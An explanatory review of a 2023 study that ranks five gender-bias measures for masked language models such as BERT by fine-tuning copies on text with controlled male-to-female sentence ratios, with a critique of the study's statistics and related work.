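# Ranking gender bias measures by planting a known bias: Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (EACL 2023)

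## The five bias measures and the earlier test against human judgement

Language models pick up stereotypes from the human-written text they learn from. Researchers have proposed many scores for how strongly a model links, say, programming with men and nursing with women. These scores can disagree about the same model, as the literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes. In *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, a short paper for the 2023 computational linguistics conference EACL, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki proposed a way to find out which scores are reliable. Masahiro Kaneko and Naoaki Okazaki worked at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, and Danushka Bollegala at the University of Liverpool and Amazon. They ranked five measures of gender bias without asking people to label examples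 as biased. An earlier ranking, by Kaneko and Bollegala alone, had depended on such labels.

### How a masked language model scores a sentence

All five measures apply to masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks. The best known is Google's BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018). To train it, they cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 30,000 and picked 15% of the positions at random. They replaced the token with a mask marker at 80% of those positions, put in a random token at 10%, and left the original in place at the remaining 10%. The model had to recover the original token at every chosen position, using the words on both sides. At each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. Given "Mary completed her [blank] in machine learning", a trained model spreads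 its probability over "PhD", "degree", "thesis" and thousands of less likely candidates.

That gives probabilities for single words, but a bias measure usually needs to compare whole sentences. A conventional language model works from left to right, so one can multiply the probability of each word given the words before it and get the probability of the sentence. A masked model uses both sides of the blank, and the multiplication no longer works. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. Hide the first token, note the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true token, put the token back, hide the next one, and add up the results:

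$$\mathrm{PLL}(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \log P(w_i \mid S_{\setminus w_i})$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of tokens in the sentence $S$, and $S_{\setminus w_i}$ is the sentence with token $w_i$ hidden. The total is negative, and between two sentences of similar length, the model favours the one with the total closer to zero. Salazar and colleagues found that these scores identified the grammatical sentence in a pair up to 3.9 percentage points more often than the probabilities of GPT-2, a conventional model, which gives some reason to treat the scores as a model's preference.

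The substitute also has flaws. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that it inflates the scores of words missing from the vocabulary. The model handles such a word as several pieces, and when only one piece is hidden, the others make it easier to predict. Kauf and Ivanova also found that the choice of formula changes results even on tightly matched sentence pairs, the kind most of the bias measures use.

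Scores of this sort are intrinsic measures, which come from the model itself before it is applied to a task. Extrinsic measures come from the behaviour of a system that uses the model. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) describes one based on predicting people's occupations from their biographies. The original dataset holds 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations. A classifier built on the language model receives each biography without the sentence that states the job, and the bias score is the gap between its success rates for men and for women.

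Kaneko and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two kinds of measure across seven masked models and their "debiased" versions. They advised against using an intrinsic score alone to decide whether to deploy a model. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) repeats the warning for newer language models. The 2023 paper compares only intrinsic measures, so it can at most identify the best of them.

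### Five scores for one sentence pair

In *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) explain the measures with the sentences "John completed his PhD in machine learning" and "Mary completed her PhD in machine learning". Under the stereotype that machine learning is a man's field, the John sentence is stereotypical and the Mary sentence is anti-stereotypical. The changed words, $M$, are "John" and "his" in the first sentence and "Mary" and "her" in the second. The shared words, $U$, are "completed", "PhD", "in", "machine" and "learning".

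**StereoSet Score (SSS).** The changed words are hidden here and the shared words stay visible. The model predicts the two blanks, and the score is the average log probability of "John" and "his":

$$\mathrm{SSS}(S) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{w \in M} \log P(w \mid U)$$

For the other sentence the input is identical, and the average is over "Mary" and "her".

The idea comes from *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), which introduced a dataset of the same name, built with crowdworkers in the United States. For the target "girl", a worker might write "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" and supply a stereotypical filler ("soft"), an anti-stereotypical one ("determined") and an unrelated one ("fish"). The unrelated filler is used to check whether the model can handle language at all. Five other workers then classified the fillers, and Nadeem and colleagues kept an item only if at least three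 agreed. The dataset has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. About half have a gap in a single sentence, like this one, and the rest offer three follow-up sentences as the options.

A weakness of SSS is that a model may favour "John" in the blank only because it is a common name.

**CrowS-Pairs Score (CPS).** *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by keeping "John" and "his" visible and having the model predict the five shared words instead, one blank at a time, starting with "completed" and then "PhD".

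$$\mathrm{CPS}(S) = \sum_{w \in U} \log P(w \mid U_{\setminus w}, M)$$

This measure compares how well "PhD" or "machine" fits a sentence about John with how well it fits the same sentence about Mary. The sum needs no averaging because the words it covers are the same in both sentences.

Nangia and colleagues also built a dataset, CrowS-Pairs, with 1,508 sentence pairs on nine types of bias. Of these pairs, 262 are about gender. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote a sentence about a historically disadvantaged group that either expressed or violated a stereotype. They then copied it, changing only the words that identify the group. One gender pair mentions a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the second sentence replaces "female" with "male". In CrowS-Pairs, then, the group changes and the description stays fixed, which is the reverse of StereoSet. The John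 and Mary pair follows the CrowS-Pairs pattern.

**All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL).** Kaneko and Bollegala hide nothing. The model receives the complete sentence and predicts every token in it, changed and shared alike:

$$\mathrm{AUL}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \log P(w_i \mid S)$$

With one token per word, the John sentence gives an average over seven predictions. The model doesn't always give a word a probability of one, even though the word is in the input, because it predicts from a compressed internal representation of the sentence that loses some information. Each word's probability depends partly on how well it fits with the others.

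**AUL with Attention weights (AULA).** "In" matters less to the meaning of the sentence than "machine", yet AUL counts them equally. AULA multiplies each term by a weight $\alpha_i$:

$$\mathrm{AULA}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \alpha_i \log P(w_i \mid S)$$

The weight is the average attention associated with the token. The model computes attention values to set how much each token contributes to the representation of the others, and Kaneko and Bollegala use them as a rough guide to importance.

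**Template-Based Score (TBS).** This one cannot use the John and Mary pair at all. It comes from Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, who called it the log probability bias score, and it works on bare templates such as "___ is a programmer". The procedure first takes the probability of "he" in that blank, $p_{tgt}$. It then hides the occupation as well, leaving "___ is a ___", and takes the probability of "he" in the first blank, $p_{prior}$. The association between "he" and "programmer" is

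$$\log \frac{p_{tgt}}{p_{prior}}$$

and the bias score is this value for "he" minus the same value for "she". To take invented numbers, suppose the word "programmer" raises "he" from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers "she" from 0.25 to 0.20. The two associations are then 0.18 and −0.22, and the score is 0.40 towards men. Zero would mean that the occupation shifts both pronouns in the same proportion.

The baseline is meant to cancel a model's general tendency to predict "he", but it may not do so completely. When Kurita and colleagues ran the score on BERT, 88.5% of a set of well-paid job titles leaned male, but so did 80.0% of a list of positive character traits and 78.9% of a list of negative ones. Since good and bad traits both leaned male, the score probably still reflects something broader than stereotypes about individual traits.

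### From sentence scores to a percentage

SSS, CPS, AUL and AULA each yield two numbers for a pair, one per sentence. To describe a model, Kaneko and Bollegala count how often the stereotypical sentence gets the higher number:

$$\text{bias score} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{(S^{st},\,S^{at})} \mathbb{I}\left(f(S^{st}) > f(S^{at})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $f$ is any of the four scoring formulas, $S^{st}$ and $S^{at}$ are the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 50 is neutral. A higher score means the model tends to favour the stereotypical sentences, and a lower score means it tends to favour the anti-stereotypical ones.

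A model can score above or below 50 depending on the formula. In the preprint of *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) report that ALBERT, a variant of BERT, scored 56.11 under CPS, 48.47 under AUL and 46.95 under AULA on the 262 gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs. It therefore appears mildly stereotypical under CPS and mildly anti-stereotypical under the other two. Some of this may be noise, because a model choosing at random on 262 pairs would typically score about three points away from 50.

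Counting wins also ignores how strong each preference is. Liu (2024), in *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models*, describes a hypothetical model that slightly prefers the stereotype in half of the pairs and strongly prefers the anti-stereotype in the other half. This model scores exactly 50 and is therefore judged unbiased. Liu proposes comparing the whole distributions of the two sets of sentence scores instead.

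### Why hide nothing?

Kaneko and Bollegala made two main criticisms of the older measures and tested both. One was that masked models often guess the hidden words wrong. Many words fit "The chess player was ___", but only the dataset's own fillers count, so the probabilities being compared may all be tiny. For BERT on StereoSet, the model's top guess matched a listed filler in 2.20% of cases under SSS, while accuracy under AUL was 92.16%. The gap was smaller on CrowS-Pairs, with 62.98% under CPS and 82.76% under AUL.

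These figures need careful interpretation because AUL sets a much easier task, with the right answer already in the input. Low accuracy is a reason to be wary of comparing two small probabilities, but it doesn't prove that the comparison is worthless. To check whether AUL merely copies its input, Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words of each sentence. BERT's accuracy on StereoSet fell from 92.16% to 62.30%, so its predictions do depend on word order. They add that many applications give a model complete sentences, which makes its predictions for masked words a slightly odd thing to measure.

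The other complaint concerned word frequency. In three billion tokens of Wikipedia and books, the usual training text for these models, Kaneko and Bollegala found that words for advantaged groups were more common than words for disadvantaged ones in all nine categories. The most common gender words were "he" and "his". To see how this affects scores, they hid every word in each CrowS-Pairs sentence, so that the model had no context. They then looked separately at pairs with a bias about the advantaged group (a man as chief executive) and pairs with a bias about the disadvantaged group (women as too sensitive). For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that learned from more text, the two sets scored 65.14 and 37.05, a gap of 28 points even though the model could see none of the words. Under AULA the gap was about 9 points. For BERT, the gap fell only from 6.8 points to 4.2.

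The experiment shows that frequency can distort predictions of hidden words. This applies less directly to CPS, which hides one shared word at a time and never hides the group words. The preprint gives only one example that is more relevant to CPS, a sentence claiming that immigrants are only good at jobs with little human contact. CPS scores the version about Americans higher, while AULA scores the version about immigrants higher. Kaneko and Bollegala attribute this to "Americans" being about twice as frequent as "Immigrants" in their corpus. If they are right, frequency affects CPS through the visible context, and the design of CPS doesn't prevent this.

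### The test against annotators

Arguments of this kind give reasons to prefer one measure, but they don't show that it detects bias better. To test that, Kaneko and Bollegala used human judgements of CrowS-Pairs. This was a meta-evaluation, meaning that it tested the measures rather than the models.

Six people rated each pair: the crowdworker who wrote it and five others who checked it. Kaneko and Bollegala counted how many of the six had marked the pair as biased, then separated pairs with more than three such ratings from the rest. They reasoned that annotators tend to disagree about weak pairs. In one weak pair, Kenny is late because he was shopping for a new phone in one version and a new dress in the other, and only two annotators labelled it as a gender stereotype.

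Next they ran a measure on a model to give every pair a bias score. The paper doesn't explain how two sentence scores become one score per pair, but the natural reading is that it's the difference between them. If the measure works, the pairs that annotators agreed on should tend to score higher.

To check this, one picks a threshold and labels every pair that scores above it as biased. The true positive rate is the share of the agreed pairs labelled biased, and the false positive rate is the share of the other pairs labelled biased. Both rates rise as the threshold is lowered. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all possible thresholds gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen pair from the agreed group scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from the other group. An area of 1 means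 perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. For BERT, the areas ranged from 0.45 for SSS, slightly worse than chance, to 0.71 for AULA.

In the 2023 paper, Kaneko and colleagues described this procedure as a rank correlation between annotator counts and bias scores. However, the 2022 paper had rejected rank correlation because the human verdict is a yes or no while the scores are continuous. The figures the 2023 paper carries over are areas under the curve.

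The test is somewhat indirect. Nangia and colleagues had already discarded any pair that fewer than three of the six people considered valid, so the low-rated group consists mostly of disputed stereotypes, with few neutral sentences to compare with the agreed stereotypes. The test also assumes that the model shares the annotators' stereotypes. If a model had no bias, an accurate measure would find no systematic difference between the two groups, so its area would be near 0.5 and it would look useless. Nobody had an independent figure for how biased BERT was, so a low area could be due to either the measure or the model.

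In 2023, Kaneko and colleagues raise more practical objections. Annotators are expensive and hard to recruit, which keeps such tests small. The test is also hard to use in other languages, because each one needs its own annotators; the CrowS-Pairs judgements come from people in the United States and concern stereotypes current there. The test also only works for measures that run on annotated pairs. TBS runs on templates, which no annotator has rated, so the test cannot rank it against the other four.

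## How the method plants a known amount of gender bias

There is no independent figure for how biased a model is, so Kaneko and colleagues train copies of one model on text with different proportions of male and female sentences, and treat the proportion as the known amount of bias. A good measure should give higher scores to the copies trained on a larger proportion of male sentences. The only human input needed to plant the bias is two short lists of words.

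### Mixing the training text

The female list has ten words: she, her, woman, female, wife, mother, girl, sister, daughter and girlfriend. The male list has eleven: he, him, his, man, male, husband, father, boy, brother, son and boyfriend. It is one word longer because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his".

Kaneko and colleagues collect sentences from a large body of ordinary text that contain at least one word from one list and none from the other. "She fixed the engine" goes into the female set and "The boy fixed the engine" into the male set. "His wife fixed the engine" is excluded because it has a word from each list. Names don't count, so "Mary fixed the engine" belongs to neither set.

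They then cut both sets down to the same size, $N$. For a chosen value $r$ between 0 and 1, they draw $Nr$ sentences at random from the male set $\mathcal{D}_m$ and $N(1-r)$ from the female set $\mathcal{D}_f$, and combine the two draws:

$$\mathcal{D}_r = S_r(\mathcal{D}_m) \cup S_{1-r}(\mathcal{D}_f), \qquad |S_r(\mathcal{D}_m)| = Nr, \quad |S_{1-r}(\mathcal{D}_f)| = N(1-r)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_r$ is the mix and each $S$ is a random draw. The bias rate $r$ is the share of male sentences in the mix. If $N = 10$, there are ten male and ten female sentences to choose from. At $r = 0.7$ the mix has seven male sentences and three female ones, and at $r = 0.2$ it has two and eight. The total is always ten, so every copy trains on the same number of sentences.

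The paper's wording differs from this in two places. Kaneko and colleagues call $r$ the "ratio" between male and female sentences, but seven to three is a ratio of about 2.3, while $r$ is 0.7. Their sentence about sampling also swaps the two sources and takes the $Nr$ sentences from the female set, so $r = 0.7$ would mean seven female sentences. But they then state that $r = 0$ gives only female sentences and $r = 1$ only male ones, so $r$ is the proportion of male sentences.

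They ran the procedure on news from News Crawl 2021 and on books from BookCorpus, which was also part of BERT's original training text. From each source they sampled 2 million sentences per gender, with a separate 100,000 as development data. If $N$ is 2 million, the mix at $r = 0.7$ contains 1.4 million male sentences and 600,000 female ones.

The models were bert-base-uncased and albert-base-v2, two small standard versions of BERT and ALBERT. Kaneko and colleagues trained each copy further on the usual task of predicting hidden words. They kept all the default training settings of Transformers, a widely used software library, but don't list the values. The usual defaults, which appear in SBERT's *Training Arguments*, are three passes through the data and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) of 0.00005. The value of $r$ ran from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, giving eleven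 copies for each pairing of model and text collection, or 44 in all.

### From eleven scores to one number

Each measure scores all eleven copies, and the last step is to calculate how closely the scores follow $r$. Kaneko and colleagues say that they used "Pearson's rank correlation coefficient", a name that mixes up two different quantities. Pearson's coefficient is not a rank correlation. It describes how close the points lie to a straight line:

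$$\frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

In this formula, $r_i$ is the rate of bias of copy $i$, $s_i$ is the score the measure gives it, and the bars mark averages. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear trend, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, first replaces each value with its rank, so it depends only on how well the scores order the copies, however unevenly they rise.

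The choice can change which measure looks better. Take two measures with invented scores for five copies:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 74 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Measure B | 50 | 61 | 60 | 59 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Measure A ranks all five copies correctly, but most of the increase in its score comes in the last step, which lowers its Pearson coefficient. Measure B ranks the three middle copies in reverse order, yet its Pearson coefficient is higher.

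Kaneko and colleagues probably used the ordinary Pearson coefficient. In the caption to their results, they describe the figures as a Pearson correlation with the "order" of the models. Because the values of $r$ are evenly spaced, numbering the copies from 1 to 11 gives the same coefficient as using $r$ itself. An earlier paper from the same group, *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages* (Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues, 2022), lists Spearman and Pearson together under "rank correlations". In one of its comparisons, across 11 English models, Spearman's coefficient was 0.41 and Pearson's was 0.63, so the two can differ a lot on real data. The coefficients in the 2023 paper range from 0.09 to 0.60.

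### Checking that the planting worked

A low correlation would be hard to interpret if the fine-tuning had failed to change the models. To check that it had changed them, Kaneko and colleagues gave the copies trained on news the template "___ is a/an [occupation]", filled with occupations that have no strong gender association, such as writer and musician. They then averaged the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank.

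At $r = 0.5$ each pronoun had a probability of almost 0.5. "He" was the likely answer at $r = 1$ and "she" at $r = 0$. Before any fine-tuning, "he" was already more likely than "she" in both models, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.28 in BERT and 0.64 and 0.22 in ALBERT.

As a side effect, the method also raises the combined probability of the two pronouns, from 0.76 in the original BERT to nearly 1 in the balanced copy. This is unsurprising, since every sentence in the mix contains a gendered word, but it means the copy at $r = 0.5$ differs from the original model in more than the loss of its male lean.

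The method controls bias less precisely when $r$ is near 0 or 1. Below $r = 0.2$, the probability of "she" is higher than the share of female sentences, and above $r = 0.8$, the probability of "he" is higher than the share of male sentences. At $r = 0.1$, for example, the probability of "she" exceeds 0.9. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that smaller steps in $r$ may not give finer control there. Equal steps in $r$ also don't produce equal steps in the pronoun probabilities, so a measure that tracked those probabilities perfectly would have a Spearman coefficient of 1 but a Pearson coefficient slightly below 1.

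They also looked at one sentence from CrowS-Pairs, "___ doesn't have time for the family due to work obligations". The original BERT gives "he" and "she" about the same probability. As $r$ rises, "he" becomes more likely and "she" less likely. At $r = 0$ the five most likely words are "she", "mum", "mother", "kim" and "woman", and at $r = 1$ they are "he", "and", "dad", "also" and "but". The original model's top five include "mom", whereas the copies at $r = 0$ and $r = 0.7$ have "mum", so the copies have apparently picked up the new text's spelling as well as its gender balance.

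These checks are good evidence that the mix controls which pronoun a model expects, though whether that amounts to stereotyping is another matter.

### The premise about word counts

The method assumes that an imbalance of gendered words in the training text affects a model's gender bias. Kaneko and colleagues support this assumption by citing two of their group's earlier papers. In *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala counted about 29.6 million uses of "he" and 16.2 million of "she" in Wikipedia and BookCorpus. They connected such imbalances to the skewed scores they found when they hid every word of a sentence, but they didn't test whether changing the counts would change the scores.

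The 2022 multilingual study is the other source. Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues wanted to measure gender bias in languages that lack a dataset like CrowS-Pairs. They took English texts with translations, used English word lists to find male and female sentences, and kept the translated versions. Their Multilingual Bias Evaluation (MBE) score compares every male sentence $T_m$ with every female sentence $T_f$:

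$$\mathrm{MBE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{T_m}\sum_{T_f} C(T_m, T_f)\;\mathbb{I}\left(A(T_m) > A(T_f)\right)}{\sum_{T_m}\sum_{T_f} C(T_m, T_f)}$$

$A$ is the AULA score of a sentence, and $\mathbb{I}$ again counts wins, here for the male sentence. The weight $C$ is the similarity between the model's representations of the two sentences. Comparisons are weighted because the sentences aren't matched pairs. "He is a baseball player" and "She is a nurse" differ in more than gender, so comparing them should count for less than comparing two sentences about nurses.

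A score above 50 means the model tends to favour the male sentences. On translated TED talks, the models for all eight languages scored above 50, from 51.44 for Spanish to 55.72 for Arabic. On news, the scores for Japanese, Russian and Indonesian were too close to 50 to distinguish from chance.

These results fit the premise but do little to test it. Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues designed their score around the link between word frequency and bias, which they took from *Unmasking the Mask*, and they compared already trained models without varying the training text.

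Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Pythia*, because they varied the pronouns in the training text. For four models of different sizes, they went back to the point where 7% of training remained and repeated the rest with the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The share of CrowS-Pairs gender items on which the model favoured the stereotype fell at every size. On a second benchmark, which tests which of two occupations a model connects with a pronoun, the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites.

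In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change to the training of OLMo 2, an open language model. They swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned occupations on which the model had shown bias, and its bias on them shrank.

So pronouns in the training text do affect measured bias. But a swap changes both how often "she" occurs and which words it occurs with, because it turns a sentence about a male engineer into one about a female engineer. Kaneko and colleagues leave the sentences as they are and change only how many of each kind the model trains on. Neither swapping experiment isolates the effect of that change.

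One study suggests that word counts alone are a poor guide to the bias of a current model. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of the newer OLMo 3 for stories about workers of unstated gender. After the first round of fine-tuning, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times as high as before. Female words outnumbered male ones in the fine-tuning text by only 7.7%, and mentions of the occupations they studied leaned male. They judged that neither pattern could account for the shift. This doesn't undermine the planting method, because a mix that runs from all female to all male is a far stronger intervention than a surplus of 7.7%.

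### Scope

Kaneko and colleagues tested only English models and only gender bias, and left other languages and other biases, such as racial and religious ones, to later work. Their word lists divide gender into male and female and leave out non-binary people. The two models are small even for 2023, with about 110 million parameters in BERT and 12 million in ALBERT.

In principle, it is easy to plant bias in another language, since this needs only unlabelled text and two word lists. The measures are harder to use in other languages because all but TBS need sentence pairs, which someone would have to write or translate for each language.

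Kaneko and colleagues add that researchers with a different definition of bias could plant that kind of bias instead. Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023) did something similar in English, Japanese and Chinese in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*. Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some planted examples taught the models stereotyped mistakes, for instance that "The woman is playing tennis" follows from "The nurse is playing tennis". Others taught mistakes that ran against the stereotype, and $r$ was the share of all the mistakes that were stereotyped.

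The bias measure that Anantaprayoon and colleagues proposed had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.997 with $r$ in all three languages. An older measure, which counted every mistake as bias, had no positive correlation with $r$ in any of them. They warned that their training data used few sentence patterns and occupations, which may have made a near-perfect correlation easy to reach.

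## The ranking of the measures and how firm it is

In all four combinations of model and training text, AULA follows the planted bias most closely and AUL comes second. The table gives the correlation between each measure's scores and $r$. The "human" columns give the area under the curve from the human-annotation test, where 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | BERT, news | BERT, books | BERT, human | ALBERT, news | ALBERT, books | ALBERT, human |
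|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AULA | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| AUL | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| CPS | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SSS | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| TBS | 0.14 | 0.09 | – | 0.25 | 0.14 | – |

Kaneko and colleagues conclude that their method ranks the measures in almost the same order as the human-annotation test. For BERT, both tests put the four measures they share in the same order. For ALBERT, only SSS and CPS change places, and on books they tie at 0.22. The abstract calls the new correlations "comparable" to the earlier results, but this can only refer to the order, because a footnote says the two kinds of figure cannot be compared in size.

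Their second conclusion is that TBS is not an accurate measure, since it ranks last every time. They add that this fits their earlier criticism of templates. The design of TBS may also lower its score, because the baseline it subtracts can shift with $r$. The paper sets no cut-off for accuracy, and TBS reaches 0.25 for ALBERT on news, higher than SSS's score in any of the other three settings.

All the correlations are modest. Even for AULA, the top measure, a linear relation with the planted bias accounts for at most 36% of the variation in scores (the square of the Pearson coefficient), and for only 18% with BERT on news. The setting also matters about as much as the measure. AULA's correlation is 0.34 for BERT on books, lower than CPS's correlation for ALBERT on news.

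### Eleven copies per correlation

Each coefficient appears to rest on eleven copies of a model, one for each value of $r$. With so few points, chance alone can produce a sizeable correlation. The usual test converts a coefficient $c$ from $n$ points into

$$t = \frac{c\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

With eleven points, $t$ must exceed 2.26 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, which requires a coefficient of about 0.60. AULA's 0.60 for ALBERT on news gives a $t$ of 2.25, close enough to the threshold that rounding could put it on either side. The other 19 coefficients fall short. One could argue for a one-sided test, since a working measure should only rise with $r$. The threshold for the coefficient would then be about 0.52, which only AUL and AULA reach, both for ALBERT on news.

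Confidence intervals show how uncertain the coefficients are. Fisher's transformation turns a coefficient $c$ into $z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+c}{1-c}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.354 for the $n = 11$ copies here. For a coefficient of 0.42, $z$ is 0.448 and its 95% interval runs from −0.245 to 1.141, which converts back to −0.24 to 0.81. For 0.60 the interval is 0.00 to 0.88. For TBS, which has a coefficient of 0.14 for BERT on news, it is −0.50 to 0.68, and most of this interval overlaps with AULA's. These intervals are approximate, because the formula assumes the eleven copies are a random sample, but their values of $r$ were chosen in advance.

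Kaneko and colleagues report no significance tests or confidence intervals. They also don't mention repeating the experiment with new sentences and a second set of trained copies, which would have shown directly how much the coefficients vary by chance.

Eleven copies can be enough when a measure follows the planted bias closely. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also used eleven values of $r$, and the interval around their lowest coefficient, 0.997, runs from about 0.99 to 1.00. Their task was easier, however, because their training examples covered only 30 occupations, with planted mistakes about 20 of them, and they tested the models on the same 30.

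### The same order four times

The best argument for the ranking is that it recurs in all four settings. If the five measures were equally good and the settings were independent, the chance that the other three settings would repeat the first one's order would be one in 120³, or about one in 1.7 million (ignoring the tie). Independence would also allow the correlations to be pooled across settings. Averaging AULA's four transformed coefficients gives a combined correlation of 0.45, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.68, which excludes zero. The same calculation for TBS gives 0.16, with an interval of −0.19 to 0.46.

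But the four settings are far from independent. They combine two models with two text collections, so each model and each collection appears twice. BERT and ALBERT were also first trained on much the same text. The word lists are the same throughout, and the four measures that need sentence pairs apparently use the same pairs from CrowS-Pairs each time. If those pairs happened to suit AULA's formula, AULA would come first in all four settings for that reason alone. AULA is also AUL with weights added, so their first and second places are hardly separate findings.

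A paired comparison of two measures could be more precise than their separate intervals suggest. All five measures score the same copies, so if one copy comes out more male-leaning than its $r$ would predict, several scores may rise together, and this shared noise partly cancels in a paired comparison. The calculation requires the correlation between the two measures' scores, which readers can't compute because the paper doesn't report scores for individual copies.

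It is still possible to work out how high that correlation would have to be. Williams's test, a standard method for comparing two correlations that share a variable, gives these thresholds for ALBERT on news:

| Comparison | Coefficients | Correlation between the two measures needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| AULA and TBS | 0.60 and 0.25 | about 0.81 |
| AULA and CPS | 0.60 and 0.37 | about 0.91 |
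| AULA and AUL | 0.60 and 0.55 | about 0.995 |

The gap between first and last place is widest in this setting. Liu found correlations of at least 0.84 between SSS, CPS, AUL and two new measures, although for ordinary models rather than bias-controlled copies. AULA's lead over CPS might therefore be significant in a paired test, but its lead over AUL almost certainly would not be.

### How much the agreement with annotators adds

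Only four measures appear in both rankings. Four measures can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random order would match the BERT result one time in 24. For ALBERT, a random order would come within one swap of neighbouring measures one time in six. The ALBERT areas also lie between 0.48 and 0.57, so none of the measures agreed with the annotators much better than chance, and there was little order among them to match.

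The two sets of figures probably come from different models as well. The BERT areas of 0.45, 0.57, 0.68 and 0.71 are identical to those Kaneko and Bollegala published in 2022. They used bert-base-cased, which distinguishes capital letters, and appear to have included all 1,508 pairs in CrowS-Pairs, which cover nine types of bias. The planted-bias runs used bert-base-uncased, which converts everything to lower case, and dealt only with gender. The 2023 paper doesn't state that it reused the old areas, but it most likely did, because a new run on a different model and a different set of pairs would be very unlikely to reproduce all four to two decimal places. The ALBERT areas may also be reused. If so, they come from albert-large-v2, a larger model than the albert-base-v2 used in the planted-bias runs.

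The version of BERT can matter a good deal. On the full CrowS-Pairs dataset, Kaneko and Bollegala got a mildly stereotypical AULA score of 54.05 for the cased model. Zalkikar and Chandra (2024), in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, got a mildly anti-stereotypical 48.21 for the uncased one. AUL also drops below the neutral score of 50, from 52.92 to 48.34, while CPS stays well above it, at 58.62 and 60.48.

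Kaneko and colleagues want to show that their test can replace the one with annotators, and for that they would need to run both on the same models and the same pairs. Agreement across different models and types of bias could still mean that the order is quite general.

Kaneko and Bollegala, who devised AUL and AULA, wrote the 2023 paper with Okazaki, so both rankings come from researchers whose own measures ranked highest. This is common in the field and doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes outside checks more valuable. The 2023 paper advises against choosing a measure based only on its correlations.

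### A retraining test by other researchers

Zalkikar and Chandra ran a similar check on bert-base-uncased, RoBERTa, and a smaller "distilled" version of each. They trained one copy of each model on the 1,508 stereotypical sentences in CrowS-Pairs and another on the 1,508 anti-stereotypical ones, both for 30 passes through the data. As in the 2023 study, the models learned by predicting hidden words.

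They then compared each copy with the original model, pair by pair. For a scoring formula $f$, let $\Delta_i = f(S^{st}_i) - f(S^{at}_i)$ be the margin by which a model prefers the stereotypical sentence of pair $i$. Their score is the percentage of pairs on which the margin grew:

$$\mathrm{BSRT} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left(\Delta_i^{\text{copy}} > \Delta_i^{\text{original}}\right)$$

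Each formula's score should be above 50 after training on stereotypes and below 50 after training on anti-stereotypes. Nine types of bias, four models and two training sets gave 72 tests of each formula. The score was on the correct side of 50 in 94% of tests for CPS, 93% for AUL and 88% for AULA, or four, five and nine errors respectively. AULA came last, but its five extra errors compared with CPS could easily be due to chance.

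Four other formulas, two new and two adapted from earlier work, scored higher, at 99% to 100%. They hide each word in turn and measure how far the true word is below the model's top guess, in either probability or rank. Two of the four also weight the words by attention, as AULA does.

Zalkikar and Chandra also tested whether each change from the original model was statistically significant. Going by their tables, CPS missed significance in 12 of the 72 cases, AUL in 17 and AULA in 19. The totals hide a sharp contrast. After training on stereotypes, CPS did worst, with 11 misses against 5 for AUL and 6 for AULA. After training on anti-stereotypes it had only 1 miss, against 12 and 13. (The paper's running text attaches these last three numbers to the wrong measures.)

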